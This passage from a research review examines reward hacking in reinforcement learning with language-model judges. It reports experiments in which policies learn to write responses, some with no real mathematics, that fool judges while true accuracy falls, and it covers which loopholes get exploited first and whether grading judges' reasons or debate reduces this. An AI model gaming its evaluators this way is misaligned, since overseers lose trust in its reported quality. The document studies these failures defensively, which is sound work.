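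More training can also make a judge worse for training a policy. A 4B reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps produced a better policy than the same judge after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also warns that a reward model's accuracy on fixed examples may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning.

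*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a more general law that includes the amount of preference data. The law closely fits results from small reward models trained on a 70B model's preferences. The paper compares reward optimization to picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. If a policy writes 16 responses whose quality varies randomly, and the noise in the scores is as large as the variation in quality, then on average half of the top-scoring response's apparent advantage is noise. This kind of error makes rewards look too good, but it can't explain a policy that learns to ignore the user's request, because that requires a systematic flaw the policy can exploit repeatedly.

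### Judges that answer only yes or no

The right answers to mathematics problems are known, so experiments can use them instead of a gold judge that may have blind spots. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems against judges that saw a solution but no answer key. The judges wrote no reasons. The reward depended on how much more likely a judge was to say "Yes" than "No" when asked if the answer was correct. The table shows the results for judges from the Qwen2.5 family, on problems the policies hadn't trained on.

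| Policy | Judge | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but the policies didn't get better at mathematics, and some got much worse. To check that improvement was possible, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2, which could be chance, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve, but they probably caused its fall to 9%, since with true answers it was still at 32% after 150 steps.

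Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less (the correlation was −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge). Late in training, the 7B judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the 1.5B judge accepted nearly all of them. But size doesn't guarantee resistance, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely in how much they were fooled.

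Many of the accepted answers look like genuine mistakes. The 7B judge accepted one in which the policy correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that wrote out the addition before answering would have a good chance of noticing the error, but Wang tested only judges that answered immediately.

Policies also exploited a stronger judge less in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where judges checked medical and science answers against lists of criteria. The weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of its decisions, while the stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92%. Policies still kept earning credit from the stronger judge for criteria that the panel said they hadn't met. The same model was the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

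### Which flaws does a policy find?

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy can learn to exploit only those it encounters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Before training, they took 14 kinds of response that contain no real mathematics but that some judges mark as correct, and measured how often the policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get the expected number of rewards per step for each kind.

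The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest expected number of rewards. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. In one run, the policy first exploited a flaw that it wrote 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted 61% of the time, for 3.3 rewards per step. The judge accepted another flaw 90% of the time, but the policy wrote it only 0.6% of the time, for 1.4 rewards per step.

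All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and the way GRPO scales rewards helps explain this. If a judge accepts 20% of the responses to a problem, each accepted response gets a relative value of about +1.9, compared with about +0.7 if it accepts 64%. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly when it works on a problem the policy can't solve.

Lyu and colleagues had to train the policy to write these responses occasionally before it would exploit anything. Without this training, only 19 of its 174,760 responses were of this type, and it exploited nothing in 300 steps. Their method can rank known flaws, but it can't predict a strategy that nobody has thought of, such as the one Liu and colleagues found. Fixing flaws one at a time may not help much, because when they blocked the first flaw a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another after a delay of only 10 or 20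 steps.

The judges tested included a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 and a version of it trained specially to check answers, both of which reason before giving a verdict. On hard problems, policies exploited the original in one run out of three and the specially trained version in all three, even though that version was more accurate on ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%). xVerify, which gives only a verdict, almost never accepted the empty responses, and no policy exploited it.

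*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes similar results for mathematics. All the judges that wrote text were highly vulnerable to such tricks, while those that gave a direct decision tended to be more robust. The paper suggests that direct judges have no intermediate reasoning for a policy to manipulate.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasons, because xVerify was built for checking answers and the judges differ in size and training. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind of empty response on 85% of problems with its reasoning mode off, so turning off reasoning isn't enough to protect a judge. The task is also much simpler than judging an essay. These judges were given the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it, so reasoning had little to add and could still go wrong.

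### Does grading the reasons make a judge harder to exploit?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training reasoning judges only on outcomes didn't prevent the policy from exploiting them, so an obvious next step is to grade the judges' reasons. The most direct evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, who trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with several judges.

An ordinary Qwen3-14B was almost as accurate a judge as the 32B Reward Reasoning Model but gave mismatched reasons much less often. Rewards rose steadily with both judges, but the policy trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. The judges also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not explain the different outcomes.

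Across all their judges, Lai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the policy's average benchmark score and the share of pairs on which the judge had both the right verdict and matching reasons. For accuracy alone, the correlation was only 0.37. The gap favors checking reasons, but most of it seems to come from one policy that collapsed. The six trained policies whose scores they list don't include that one, and for them the correlations are 0.90 with matching reasons required and 0.81 for accuracy alone.

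The average score also obscures the difference between two groups of benchmarks. A program can check the answers on five of the eight, which cover mathematics, science, code and precise instructions. Language models score the other three, including Arena-Hard. The table averages the two groups separately.

| Judge that trained the policy | Five checkable benchmarks | Three judge-scored benchmarks |
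|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, prompted | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, outcome-only training | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, graded on its reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, prompted | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, outcome-only training | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, graded on its reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Every judge raised the judge-scored results by at least 12 points and lowered results on checkable benchmarks. Grading the reasons reduced the loss on checkable benchmarks from 4.1 points to 2.4 for the 8B judge and from 2.0 to 0.8 for the 14B judge. This is modest evidence for grading the reasons, but at 8B, a judge with no special training lowered the checkable results least.

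The drop on checkable tasks could have happened without the policies exploiting their judges. The policy was already good at mathematics and code, and training on ordinary chat prompts may have made it forget a little. These scores also can't show whether the large gains on judge-scored tasks are real improvements in conversation or come from learning to write what language models rate highly.

Most of the other support for grading reasons has the same weakness. Binghai Wang and colleagues' largest policy gain was on Arena-Hard's creative writing test, where Liu and colleagues' policy scored 90% by fooling the judge. Li and colleagues also evaluated their policies on Arena-Hard, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, so they relied on a language model to measure whether training with a language model judge had worked.

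This doesn't mean those policies were using an exploit. Their scores were much lower, and an exploit as blatant as the one Liu and colleagues found would be obvious to anyone who read a few responses. A milder exploit, such as sounding slightly more confident, would be harder to spot. Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same weaknesses, and Liu and colleagues' policy exploited two quite different ones.

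Grading reasons is also a limited defense because the grades apply to ordinary responses from a preference dataset, and an exploit is unlike any of them. A judge can learn to explain ordinary choices perfectly and still be fooled by something new. Liu and colleagues suggest updating judges during development, for instance by training them on the responses that fooled them. Human reasons could be especially valuable there, since a reason such as "this doesn't do what the user asked" would identify what is wrong with a whole class of exploits.

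Another option is to have an opponent supply the reasons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy learns by trying to convince a judge that also sees counterarguments. Accuracy peaked higher than with ordinary training and stayed high, whereas ordinary training raised the reward while accuracy fell. The policy itself writes the counterarguments, so the criticism may improve as the policy becomes more capable, unlike the reasons of a judge that was graded only once, before policy training began.

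A proper test of graded reasons would start with two copies of the same judge, one trained only on outcomes and one also graded on human reasons. Each would train several policies for well over 1,000 steps. Zongqi Wang and colleagues stopped at 100 steps when they compared policies in this way, while the exploit in Liu and colleagues' experiment increased sharply only after 700. Training steps differ in size between experiments, but 100 is probably too few. People would rate the policies' responses at regular intervals, because a language model could miss the same exploits as the judge.
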